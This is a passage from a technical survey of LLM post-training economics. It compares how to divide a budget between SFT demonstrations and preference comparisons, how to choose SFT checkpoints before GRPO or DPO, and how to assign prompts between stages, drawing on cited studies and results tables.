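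The cost of computing is negligible compared with human annotation, but less so compared with synthetic annotation. Wang and colleagues estimate that computing costs between \$0.00002 and \$0.0003 per training example. The higher figure, for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, is about a quarter of what Raghavendra and colleagues paid for a synthetic comparison.

### Simulated price ratios

Raghavendra and colleagues simulated ratios of demonstration price to comparison price of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5 for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and instruction following. For 5:1, for example, they priced a demonstration at \$0.005 and a comparison at \$0.001. They then rescaled the horizontal axis of their earlier plots from number of examples to dollars.

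SFT alone was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a comparison. At most other price ratios, it was better to do some SFT and then spend more of the budget on comparisons.

"More" can mean more money or more examples, and the difference is large. The table gives the share of the budget a developer would have to spend on demonstrations to keep buying three comparisons per demonstration.

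| Price ratio, demonstration to comparison | Share of money spent on demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 1:5 | 6% |
| 1:1 | 25% |
| 2:1 | 40% |
| 5:1 | 63% |
| 10:1 | 77% |

If each demonstration costs ten times as much as a preference example, a developer who kept the three-to-one ratio would spend most of the budget on demonstrations. That ratio came from experiments that treated the two prices as equal, so there is no reason to expect it to remain the best one here. It makes more sense to buy fewer demonstrations, as long as there are still enough for SFT to work.

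### The near-optimal region

Exact ratios may not matter very much anyway. Wang and colleagues looked for all the splits that come close to the best score, which they call the near-optimal region. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(B) = \Big\{ r \in [0,1] : S(r,B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} S(r',B) \Big\}$$

In an invented example, SFT shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent score 40, 76, 80, 77 and 73. With a 5 per cent tolerance, a split must score at least 76, so the region runs from 25 to 75 per cent and covers half the range. With a 10 per cent tolerance, the threshold falls to 72, so SFT alone also qualifies and the region covers 75 per cent of the range.

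Wang and colleagues tested those five shares on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer. They tested the largest, a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, only on the mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The main analysis uses DPO with budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples. The team repeated it on the Llama models using GRPO with automatic rewards.

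At a 10 per cent tolerance, the region covered 55 to 75 per cent of the range on most tasks for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A width of 75 per cent on this grid means that only one end of the range failed. The usual failure is training with no SFT, so the 75 per cent figure supports little advice beyond doing some SFT.

Wang and colleagues then varied the price of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a comparison. The experiments used DPO and measured the shares in money. They left out the split with no SFT, which did consistently worse than the others. On mathematics and summarization, the region of good splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of split then matters less.

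Part of the explanation may be that the splits become more alike as demonstrations become more expensive. Suppose a comparison costs \$0.001 and the budget is \$10. If a demonstration costs the same as a comparison, spending 25 or 75 per cent of the budget on demonstrations buys 2,500 or 7,500 of them. If a demonstration costs ten times as much, the same shares buy 250 or 750, so the gap between the two runs shrinks from 5,000 demonstrations to 500.

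The results look quite different when comparisons cost more than demonstrations. DPO takes two to three times as much GPU time per example as SFT, so Wang and colleagues also ran a test with the budget measured in GPU time, where a comparison uses about twice as much of the budget as a demonstration. On mathematics, the region for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model shrank to a single share, even at a 10 per cent tolerance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it covered 25 per cent of the range. This is one task and one model family, but it suggests that a developer who pairs cheap synthetic demonstrations with human comparisons shouldn't count on a wide margin for error.

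### Using a small model to choose the split

Trying every split on a large model is expensive, so Wang and colleagues propose a search on a small one:

1. Take the smallest model in the family and train it with SFT shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, using the full budget planned for the large model.
2. Set a tolerance of between 5 and 10 per cent.
3. Find the small model's near-optimal region and use its midpoint for the large model, or the nearest share from step 1.

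The researchers checked this procedure against their existing runs with Llama and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on all four tasks. The chosen share met a 5 per cent tolerance on the larger model in 94.3 per cent of cases and a 10 per cent tolerance in 97.1 per cent.

These success rates are less impressive than they sound, because a 10 per cent tolerance is generous. If the best split gets 80 per cent of mathematics problems right, a split that gets 72 per cent right still counts as near-optimal, although it makes 40 per cent more mistakes and many developers would consider the training run a failure.

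A relative tolerance is even harder to interpret for helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues scored with a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between rewards are meaningful, so adding 5 to every score would leave the preferences unchanged but would change the near-optimal region. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 afterwards. The untrained model is 13 per cent below the trained one, but with 5 added to both scores it would be only 4 per cent below and would count as near-optimal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the region may be wide in this case partly because the training helped so little.

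The measure of transfer between models has a similar weakness. It is the fraction of the small model's acceptable shares that are also acceptable for the large model. If four of the five shares are acceptable for the large model, a share picked at random will succeed 80 per cent of the time, so the measure can be high even when the small model is a poor guide. A fairer test is whether the small model's choice of share does better than a fixed guess. Wang and colleagues compared it with always using 50 per cent.

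| Task and family | Tolerance | Success with shares from the small model | Success with a fixed 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

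The small model clearly provides useful information at the 5 per cent tolerance. At 10 per cent, the fixed guess does much better than it did at 5 per cent, and on one task it matches the small model. Wang and colleagues didn't include a comparison with a fixed 25 per cent, which would matter most to a reader of Raghavendra and colleagues.

They also found that regions generally get wider as models get larger, but they attribute this to the fixed percentage tolerance and don't claim that larger models are less sensitive to the split. A larger model usually has a higher best score, so 10 per cent of that score is more points and lets in more splits. When they replaced the percentage with a fixed number of points, based on the smallest model's best score, the regions for Llama on mathematics got narrower as the models got larger, and only one share fell within the region for the 8-billion-parameter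 model. Transfer remained good in the other three settings they checked, which is better evidence for the procedure than the headline success rates.

The grid of five shares is also coarse. A finer grid of nine gave similar results for the Llama models on mathematics and summarization, but its lowest share above zero was 12.5 per cent. Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance on mathematics improved sharply somewhere between an SFT share of zero and 10 per cent. Neither grid has a point inside that range, where a developer facing expensive demonstrations would most want one.

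For human data, the biggest obstacle is the cost of annotating enough examples for the search. The run with a 100 per cent share needs a full budget's worth of demonstrations, and the run with a zero share needs a full budget's worth of comparisons, so a developer planning to spend \$10,000 would have to buy \$20,000 of data to find out how to divide it. Skipping these two runs would reduce this to \$15,000. Wang and colleagues leave search costs out of the budget and compare only computing, which by their own estimates costs less than annotation. Five runs of 10,000 examples on a 1-billion-parameter model cost about \$2.10 in computing.

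The procedure is therefore practical when the annotations are synthetic or when the developer already has a large dataset for a similar task. Running the search on synthetic data and applying the result to human data might also work, but Wang and colleagues tested transfer between model sizes, not between kinds of annotation. A smaller pilot is risky because the ranking of the splits often changed below 5,000 examples.

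### Do the two sets of advice conflict?

The wide region that Wang and colleagues report is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' preference for comparisons, since the best split may be only slightly better than others in the region. Wang and colleagues' choice of the midpoint conflicts more with that preference. If any share of the budget from 25 to 100 per cent can acceptably go to demonstrations, the midpoint is 62.5 per cent, which is most of the budget. They prefer the midpoint because it stays acceptable if the region shifts slightly between the small model and the large one. That is a sensible precaution when the lower edge of the region is close to the cold start.

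If a wide range of splits score about the same, the developer can choose the cheapest. That is a reason to buy mostly comparisons wherever they cost less than demonstrations, even if they do nothing to raise the score. With demonstrations at \$1.00 and comparisons at \$0.67, 10,000 examples cost \$7,525 when a quarter are demonstrations and \$9,175 when three quarters are. If demonstrations cost \$6.70 and the price of comparisons stays the same, those two mixtures cost \$21,775 and \$51,925.

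### A \$10,000 budget

Suppose a developer has \$10,000 and pays \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per comparison. Spending 25 per cent of the money on demonstrations buys 2,500 of them, and the remaining \$7,500 buys about 11,190 comparisons. Demonstrations then make up 18 per cent of the examples. To raise their share to 25 per cent, the developer would have to spend 33 per cent of the money on them. Either choice is reasonable on the evidence, since both provide thousands of demonstrations and well over 5,000 examples in total.

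If the price of a demonstration rises to \$6.70, ten times that of a comparison, the choice becomes harder.

| Price of a demonstration | Money share | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Share by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1.00 | 25% | 2,500 | 11,190 | 18% |
| \$1.00 | 33% | 3,320 | 9,970 | 25% |
| \$6.70 | 25% | 370 | 11,190 | 3% |
| \$6.70 | 67% | 1,000 | 4,930 | 17% |
| \$6.70 | 77% | 1,150 | 3,440 | 25% |

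Spending 25 per cent of the budget on SFT now buys only about 370 demonstrations. Nobody has established exactly when an SFT set becomes too small, and the answer surely depends on the task. In the cold-start experiments, 1,000 demonstrations were enough to teach the format of school mathematics answers. Raghavendra and colleagues tested no sizes between 100 and 1,000, so a developer can only guess whether 370 would be enough.

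A safer approach is to choose the number of demonstrations first and then calculate their share of the budget. If SFT needs at least $n$ demonstrations at a price of $c_d$ each, their share of a budget $B$ has to be at least $n c_d / B$. For $n$ = 1,000 and a budget of \$10,000, that is 10 per cent at \$1.00 per demonstration and 67 per cent at \$6.70. At \$10.00, the demonstrations use up the whole budget. At prices like that, a developer could spend everything on SFT or find a cheaper source of demonstrations.

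### Spending the money on synthetic data instead

One cheap source of SFT data is the comparisons themselves. Banerjee and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the same pairs, so they spent the whole budget on comparisons and had no split to choose. They asked whether to buy human or synthetic pairs. They priced human pairs at \$1.30 each, while synthetic pairs cost about \$0.01 for helpfulness and \$0.02 for summarization. Nearly all of the synthetic cost came from having a language model judge each pair 32 times, so collecting fewer votes would cost much less.

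At these prices, \$1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. The three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, made most of their gains from synthetic data within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. On helpfulness, human pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset overtook the best synthetic result for only two of the models, and only at a budget of \$13,000. On summarization, human pairs never caught up. Training on a small human set could even make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B beat the reference summary 41 per cent of the time before training but only 20 per cent after training on 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs, or \$7,800, to return to 41 per cent.

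A language model judged these tests, and it may have favored the kind of answer that another language model had selected for the synthetic training set. Banerjee and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two members of their team on 50 pairs per task and found 66 to 78 per cent agreement. The two people agreed with each other about as often, but the check is small given the size of the claimed advantage.

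Cheap data isn't always useful, whoever produces it. Training on comparisons inferred from Reddit scores made all three models tested worse. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a carefully checked starting set barely improved the reward model.

Banerjee and colleagues also divided \$13,000 between human and synthetic pairs, spending 95 to 99 per cent of it on the human ones. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone. But they used the same mixture for both training stages. They didn't try the combination that current prices favor, which is synthetic demonstrations for SFT and human comparisons for the preference stage.

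## How much supervised training to do first, and on which examples

A developer can train on the same demonstrations once or thirty times, saving copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the SFT checkpoint with the best test score is often the wrong one to take into the next stage. Nearly all of them used RLVR as that stage, so their results apply best to methods that sample new answers and less well to DPO on stored comparisons.

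### Why a better SFT score can lead to a worse final model

*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics demonstrations and compared three checkpoints. It measured pass@1 (the chance that a single sampled answer is correct), pass@k (the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct) and entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50 per cent and 0.06 if the probabilities are 99 and 1 per cent.

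| Checkpoint | Entropy | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| Moderately trained (2 epochs) | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Overtrained (32 epochs) | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

Thirty extra epochs of supervised training raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@k. The overtrained model gave nearly the same answer every time, so extra attempts helped it less. It also gained much less from reinforcement learning. *EvoLM* (2025) reports the same shrinking gains for a 1-billion-parameter model trained for up to 32 epochs on 100,000 examples.

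GRPO needs variety because it learns only from groups in which some answers succeed and others fail. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers has mixed rewards with probability

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. One solves half the prompts every time and never solves the rest, so all the answers to a given prompt get the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal. The other solves every prompt half the time, so 99 per cent of its groups of eight answers contain both correct and incorrect ones.

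Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight sampled answers have identical rewards once $p$, the chance that an answer is correct, falls below about 8 per cent. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 1 to 5.8 epochs. More SFT raised its pass@1 from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent, but the best pass@10 it reached during GRPO fell from 80.6 to 48.1 per cent.

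The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In a separate test with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7 per cent for the one-epoch model and 55.3 per cent for the 5.8-epoch model, a much smaller gap. GRPO also lowered pass@10 at every SFT length. Longer SFT did not harm a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in this way. That model solved at least 35 per cent of problems on one attempt before GRPO, and a model that is already good at the task can apparently tolerate more SFT.

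Narrow sampling may be only part of the explanation. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blame a mismatch between the demonstrations and the answers the model produces during reinforcement learning.

### Predicting the final result

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this problem, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the number and choice of demonstrations and the number of epochs, then ran GRPO and averaged pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks.

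Higher SFT scores preceded worse final models in several cases:

- Training on the same examples for eight epochs gave a better SFT score than two epochs but a visibly worse result after GRPO.
- A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving through four epochs of SFT, while its final score stopped improving after two.
- SFT on the shortest solutions raised scores faster than SFT on a random selection, but the models ended up worse after GRPO. The short solutions resembled what the models already wrote, so they were easy to imitate and probably taught less.

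With the same amount of SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually work better than one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO. A developer who pays for each demonstration therefore has a reason to try a second epoch before buying more.

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors than the SFT score. One is the loss on demonstrations held out from training, which rises when the model starts to memorize its training set. The other is pass@64. To estimate pass@k, they sample $n$ answers to a problem, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

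$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of ten answers is correct, pass@1 is 10 per cent and pass@5 is 50 per cent.

The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the final score, where 1 means the predictor ranks the models in the same order as the final score.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score (pass@1) | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
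|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Developers can't use held-out loss to compare models trained on different kinds of examples, because the loss also depends on how closely the held-out set resembles each training set. The SFT score is still a fairly good guide, and is unreliable mainly for choosing between strong candidates.

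Pass@64 doesn't always predict GRPO results either. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, it stayed between 90 and 93 per cent for all the Qwen checkpoints, although they did very differently in GRPO. A problem counts as solved if the model gets it right once in 64 attempts, but at that rate a group of eight answers will usually contain no correct one. When pass@64 is near its ceiling, a smaller k, closer to the group size, may be more informative.

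Kang and colleagues tested only GRPO, and only on mathematics, and left DPO for later work. For each setting, they reported the best result from at least four GRPO runs, so the predictions will probably be less accurate for a developer who does only one run.

### Stopping SFT early

In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing the SFT checkpoint by the diversity of its answers. They found that a model can drift too far from the base model even before it overfits in the usual sense. They measure diversity with entropy and self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a model's answers share, so lower self-BLEU means more varied answers. On mathematics benchmarks, the most diverse checkpoints consistently did better after reinforcement learning than those with the best SFT scores.

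They also propose the Adaptive Early-Stop Loss, which does some of this automatically. It adjusts training for individual tokens and short sequences to balance learning new patterns against staying close to the base model, and it improved the final results further. *SED-SFT* (2026) instead adds a reward for entropy at selected tokens. This slightly lowered scores after SFT but raised them after reinforcement learning, by an average of 2.06 points on one model and 1.20 on another.

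Entropy is a poor stopping rule by itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the undertrained model had the highest entropy of the three and the lowest pass@k. Entropy thresholds also don't transfer well between models. Aphale and Liu set a warning level of 0.18 for their Qwen model, and the DeepSeek model did well when GRPO started from a checkpoint at 0.185.

The best number of epochs also varies. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compared one to five epochs for a model that navigates screens, and one epoch led to the highest final reward. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from SFT checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model at epochs 1, 8 and 16, and only the run from epoch 8 avoided collapse. Epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than epoch 8, so following the usual rule of choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have led to collapse.

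For DPO, the evidence is thinner and contradictory. *Zephyr* (2023), an early chat model with 7 billion parameters, did best with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. After more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made it worse. But *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of detecting security flaws in code, found that more SFT consistently improved the results of later DPO. The GRPO explanation doesn't apply directly to DPO, because every stored comparison has a chosen and a rejected answer, no matter how little the model's own samples vary.

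A developer using DPO can try starting from several checkpoints. One run on 10,000 comparisons costs about \$3 at the computing price Wang and colleagues estimated for an 8-billion-parameter model. The developer has already paid for the comparisons, although they will suit some checkpoints better than others if the responses in them came from a particular checkpoint.

### Assigning prompts by difficulty

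If SFT should be short, the choice of demonstrations matters more. *Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the 7,473 GSM8K training problems by how often a small model could already solve them. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Problems with a success rate of at least 75 per cent were simple, those below 25 per cent were hard, and the rest were medium.

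With the same number of training tokens, SFT on medium problems followed by hard ones gave the best pass@8. Hard problems alone gave the worst, apparently because the larger model's solutions were too difficult for such small models to imitate. He and colleagues therefore had a larger model rewrite the hard solutions, filling in missing steps and cutting repetition. Their full method then assigned the data as follows:

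- SFT used the medium problems, then the hard ones with rewritten solutions.
- GRPO used every problem that the model solved at least once when sampled after SFT.
- Problems with no successes went back to SFT, with a larger model's diagnosis of the error and a corrected solution.

After two rounds, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 49.7 per cent for Qwen and 48.5 per cent for Llama, compared with 44.1 and 39.2 per cent for GRPO alone. The method had much more help from a larger model than GRPO alone did, so the sorting can't account for the whole gain. In a narrower and more convincing test, removing the problems with no successes from GRPO raised the average by about 2 points for each model, and returning them to SFT added a little over 1 point more.

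The sorting also showed that demonstrations were least needed for simple problems, which made up 35 per cent of the set for Qwen and 47 per cent for Llama. The initial SFT used none of these problems.

In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) appear to recommend the reverse. They had a 4-billion-parameter model rate the difficulty of science and general reasoning problems from 1 to 5, then used problems rated 1 to 3 for SFT and those rated 4 or 5 for GRPO. On one dataset, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model averaged 43.8 on four benchmarks, compared with 42.9 when GRPO used a random selection, 41.8 with SFT only and 37.6 with GRPO only. Sorting by difficulty added 0.9 points, much less than including SFT did. It also sorted the problems by subject, since about 78 per cent of the 4s and 96 per cent of the 5s were mathematics.

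The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they use "hard" differently. He and colleagues' hard problems are ones that a particular model usually fails, while Hu and colleagues' require many steps of reasoning. A model may still solve some of the latter, especially after SFT. GRPO can't use a problem that the current model never solves. Qu (2026) found this in *Primitives and Paths*, using synthetic tasks that combine several simple skills. Models that could perform each skill separately failed to improve if they never sampled a complete solution, but a modest number of demonstrations that made success possible led to large gains.

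Still, it may not be worth writing a demonstration for every prompt the model can't solve. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, got better general reasoning from SFT when they left out problems that the model had never solved during a separate reinforcement learning run. They used only SFT and did not rewrite the solutions, so their result fits He and colleagues' finding that small models learn badly from raw solutions to hard problems.

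### Choosing varied demonstrations

A model can learn more from one correct solution than from another. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) represented each solution's reasoning steps and their order numerically. From the same pool, they selected two SFT sets of equal size, one with widely varied representations and one with similar ones. They fine-tuned a version of the model on each set, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning.

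A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on the varied set scored 16.9 points higher in pass@8 on puzzle types absent from SFT, based on a single run for each set. In mathematics, varied selection still raised pass@8 by 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten benchmarks when one model wrote all the candidate solutions.

These comparisons exaggerate the practical benefit, because nobody would deliberately choose near-duplicates. On three public datasets, the method beat random selection and several other selection methods in every comparison, with relative gains of 1.2 to 10.8 per cent. It needs no GPU and took about three hours on a pool of 2.1 million solutions.

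Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy than the other model, yet it had mixed rewards on more prompts (54.7 per cent against 46.9 per cent). The GRPO explanation predicts this, but the test had only 64 prompts, so the difference is five prompts.

Discarding surplus solutions makes sense when a model wrote them cheaply. A developer who pays people to write solutions would do better to ask for variety in advance, for example by giving the same prompt to annotators who approach it differently. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that solutions from twelve models prepared a student model better than the same number from one model, but they did not test human writers.

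### A procedure, with ten prompts

These results suggest the following procedure for a task with checkable answers. No study has tested all the steps together.

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and record the success rate. If the base model doesn't yet answer in a form that the checker can read, give it a little SFT first, or the cold start will make every prompt look hard.
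2. Buy no demonstration for prompts with a success rate of 75 per cent or more.
3. Buy demonstrations for the rest, with the steps spelled out for the hardest. Train on the 25 to 75 per cent group first, then on the prompts below 25 per cent.
4. Save several checkpoints. Drop any with both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then choose the one with the highest pass@k. If two are close, prefer the one with more varied answers.
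5. Sample each prompt again from that checkpoint. Send prompts with mixed results to the second stage, set aside those the model always solves, and get a new demonstration for those it never solves.

The table applies this to ten invented prompts. The fifth column estimates the chance that a group of eight new answers will have mixed rewards.

| Prompt | Correct before SFT, of 16 | Demonstration | Correct after SFT, of 16 | Chance of mixed rewards | Next step |
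|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | No | 16 | 0% | Set aside |
| B | 15 | No | 16 | 0% | Set aside |
| C | 13 | No | 14 | 66% | Second stage |
| D | 11 | Yes, early | 14 | 66% | Second stage |
| E | 8 | Yes, early | 12 | 90% | Second stage |
| F | 6 | Yes, early | 11 | 95% | Second stage |
| G | 3 | Yes, late | 8 | 99% | Second stage |
| H | 1 | Yes, late | 5 | 95% | Second stage |
| I | 0 | Yes, late | 2 | 66% | Second stage |
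| J | 0 | Yes, late | 0 | 0% | New demonstration |

The developer buys seven demonstrations instead of ten. Prompt I was useless for GRPO at the start but has become usable, so the second round of sampling is worth doing. The two stages share six prompts, so a developer who wants to keep the stages separate would have to divide those prompts between them.

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model solves a prompt. A model that solves a prompt 10 per cent of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 19 per cent of the time, but will almost never fail all of 64. Extra samples are most useful for prompts with no successes in the first 16.

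### When only human preferences exist

A request such as "write a kind rejection letter" has no checker and therefore no success rate. The nearest tested substitute is Hu and colleagues' difficulty rating, which a model assigned without having to check an answer. However, they still used reference answers to calculate the GRPO rewards, and the gain over random selection was small. A rating also describes the prompt in general, so it may not match how difficult the prompt is for a particular model.

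A developer could use a reward model to get an estimate specific to the model being trained. For each prompt, the developer would sample several answers from that model and count how many the reward model scores above an answer that a person has already approved. This is a reasonable extension of the method, but none of these studies tried it, and the reward model's mistakes would put some prompts in the wrong training stage.

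People can also judge the samples directly. Sencar and colleagues' expert demonstrations covered questions that models had answered badly. Their success is the best evidence from human data for collecting demonstrations where a model fails, though the study did not compare them with demonstrations for randomly chosen questions.

Screening every prompt this way can cost more than it saves. At \$0.67 per comparison, judging eight answers in four pairs costs \$2.68, while buying the demonstration might cost \$1.00. Screening makes more sense when demonstrations require expensive experts, since a few quick judgments may show that a demonstration is unnecessary.

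## Reusing or separating prompts between the stages

Prompt overlap is the fraction of second-stage prompts that SFT also used. In the ten-prompt example, SFT had already used six of the seven second-stage prompts, so the overlap is 86 per cent. Whether this does any harm depends partly on what the developer reuses along with the prompt. For example, an annotator has already written a demonstration for the request to explain a security deposit to a new tenant.

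| What the developer reuses | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Both responses | The SFT model writes two fresh explanations and an annotator picks the better one |
| The prompt and a good response | The rejected response | The demonstration doubles as the chosen response, next to a rambling answer from a model |
| The prompt, several times within the preference data | The pairings | Four explanations yield six comparisons |
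| The reward model's prompts | The answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning | The reward model learns from comparisons of explanations, then scores new explanations of the same thing |

### Old prompts with new responses

While preparing the DPO data for Tülu 3 in 2024, Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts that had been used in SFT with prompts from the same datasets that had not. Language models wrote and judged the responses. The unused prompts gave slightly better average results, but the best mixture contained both kinds.

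A narrower test suggested the opposite. Lambert and colleagues added prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, to an otherwise fixed mixture.

| WildChat prompts in the mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reused only | 62.27 |
| None | 61.83 |
| Reused and unused | 61.55 |

These differences are too small to trust. The published results appear to include the reused-only mixture a second time, with a score of 61.25, which would put it last instead of first. In a separate check on the 70-billion-parameter model, the average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 when only the random seed for SFT changed. The unused WildChat set in the final data was also nearly five times as large as the reused one (82,783 prompts against 17,207), so adding it probably changed the balance of the mixture. Lambert and colleagues left the unused set out of the final data for their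 8-billion-parameter model and kept it for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Later models from the Allen Institute still reuse many prompts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, counts 117,025 reused SFT prompts and 17,703 reused WildChat prompts in the preference data for OLMo 2. Together they make up about 36 per cent of the total.

Judging by dataset names, probably no more than about 56 per cent of the 200,000 DPO prompts for Olmo 3 Think had appeared in that model's SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues label only 33,867 of the prompts as "not used in SFT", but the rest came from the SFT data of Olmo 3 Instruct, and Think's SFT used a different list of datasets.

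*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for its own models, lists 302,406 SFT demonstrations and 30,248 DPO comparisons from WildChat. Several of its mathematics sources have the same ten-to-one ratio, so the DPO prompts may be a one-tenth sample of the SFT prompts. These counts don't show whether fresh prompts would have worked better.

Raghavendra and colleagues kept their prompts separate after early trials with reuse went badly, but they give no figures for those trials. The harm could well have been larger than in Tülu 3, because if the trials resembled the main experiments, the datasets were small and the model was trained on each shared prompt four times.

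For DPO, the evidence slightly favors fresh prompts where they are easy to get, but it doesn't justify discarding good comparisons just because SFT has already used their prompts.

### Several comparisons from one prompt

Preference data can be enlarged by comparing more responses to the same prompts. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, has four responses to each prompt, which can form six different pairs. By using more of these pairs, Lambert and colleagues expanded 64,000 comparisons to 180,000 and then 383,000 without adding any prompts. On average, the largest set did no better than the smallest. Scores fell slightly on GSM8K, on a reading test (DROP) and on a chat test (AlpacaEval) as the duplication increased. When they added new prompts instead, several scores rose noticeably.

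This isn't surprising, because the six pairs contain no judgments beyond the original four ratings. If the responses score 4.5, 4, 3 and 2, those scores already determine the winner of every pair. The best response is chosen in three pairs and the worst is rejected in three, so training on all six is a bit like making extra passes over the same text.

New responses to repeated prompts don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's Ling Team added repeated prompts to its DPO data, with extra responses sampled at different temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). The model performed slightly worse than with the original dataset. The team concluded that diverse, unique prompts matter more than volume.

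A developer who can afford six human judgments should therefore usually collect them on six different prompts. However, language models supplied the ratings or helped select the responses in these experiments. Human annotators often disagree, so a second or third opinion on the same pair might be worth more than another pair. Neither experiment tested this.

Repetition causes much less trouble when the model writes new answers on every pass. In their RLVR experiments on GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues went through the 7,473 training problems about 13 times. Ettinger and colleagues extended the RLVR stage of their 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300 by making further passes over the same prompts. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell by about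 5 points. They stopped because they ran out of computing time, though performance was still improving.

### Overlap in a Lean translation task

The largest effect of overlap in these studies comes from GRPO. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, trained Qwen 3 8B to translate mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The model had to state each theorem correctly but didn't have to prove it.

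Su and colleagues drew none, 30 per cent or all of the GRPO prompts from the SFT set and kept the other settings the same. SFT ran for two epochs on 20,000 statements with correct translations. GRPO then used about 16,000 prompts, with eight attempts at each. Attempts that did not compile in Lean scored 0, and Google's Gemini Flash 3 scored the rest from 0 to 1 by comparing them with a correct translation.

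They tested the models on 495 problems from China's college entrance examination (Gaokao-Formal) and 672 from a university mathematics competition (PutnamBench). A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and Gemini scored it at least 0.7. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Training | Gaokao, faithful | Putnam, faithful | Gaokao, compiles | Putnam, compiles |
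|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 3.3 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| GRPO only | 28.1 | 11.9 | 50.9 | 36.1 |
| SFT only | 41.0 | 14.3 | 61.8 | 28.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO with 0% overlap | 51.4 | 23.6 | 77.6 | 47.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO with 30% overlap | 48.6 | 22.9 | 76.4 | 46.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO with 100% overlap | 40.6 | 14.7 | 62.9 | 29.1 |

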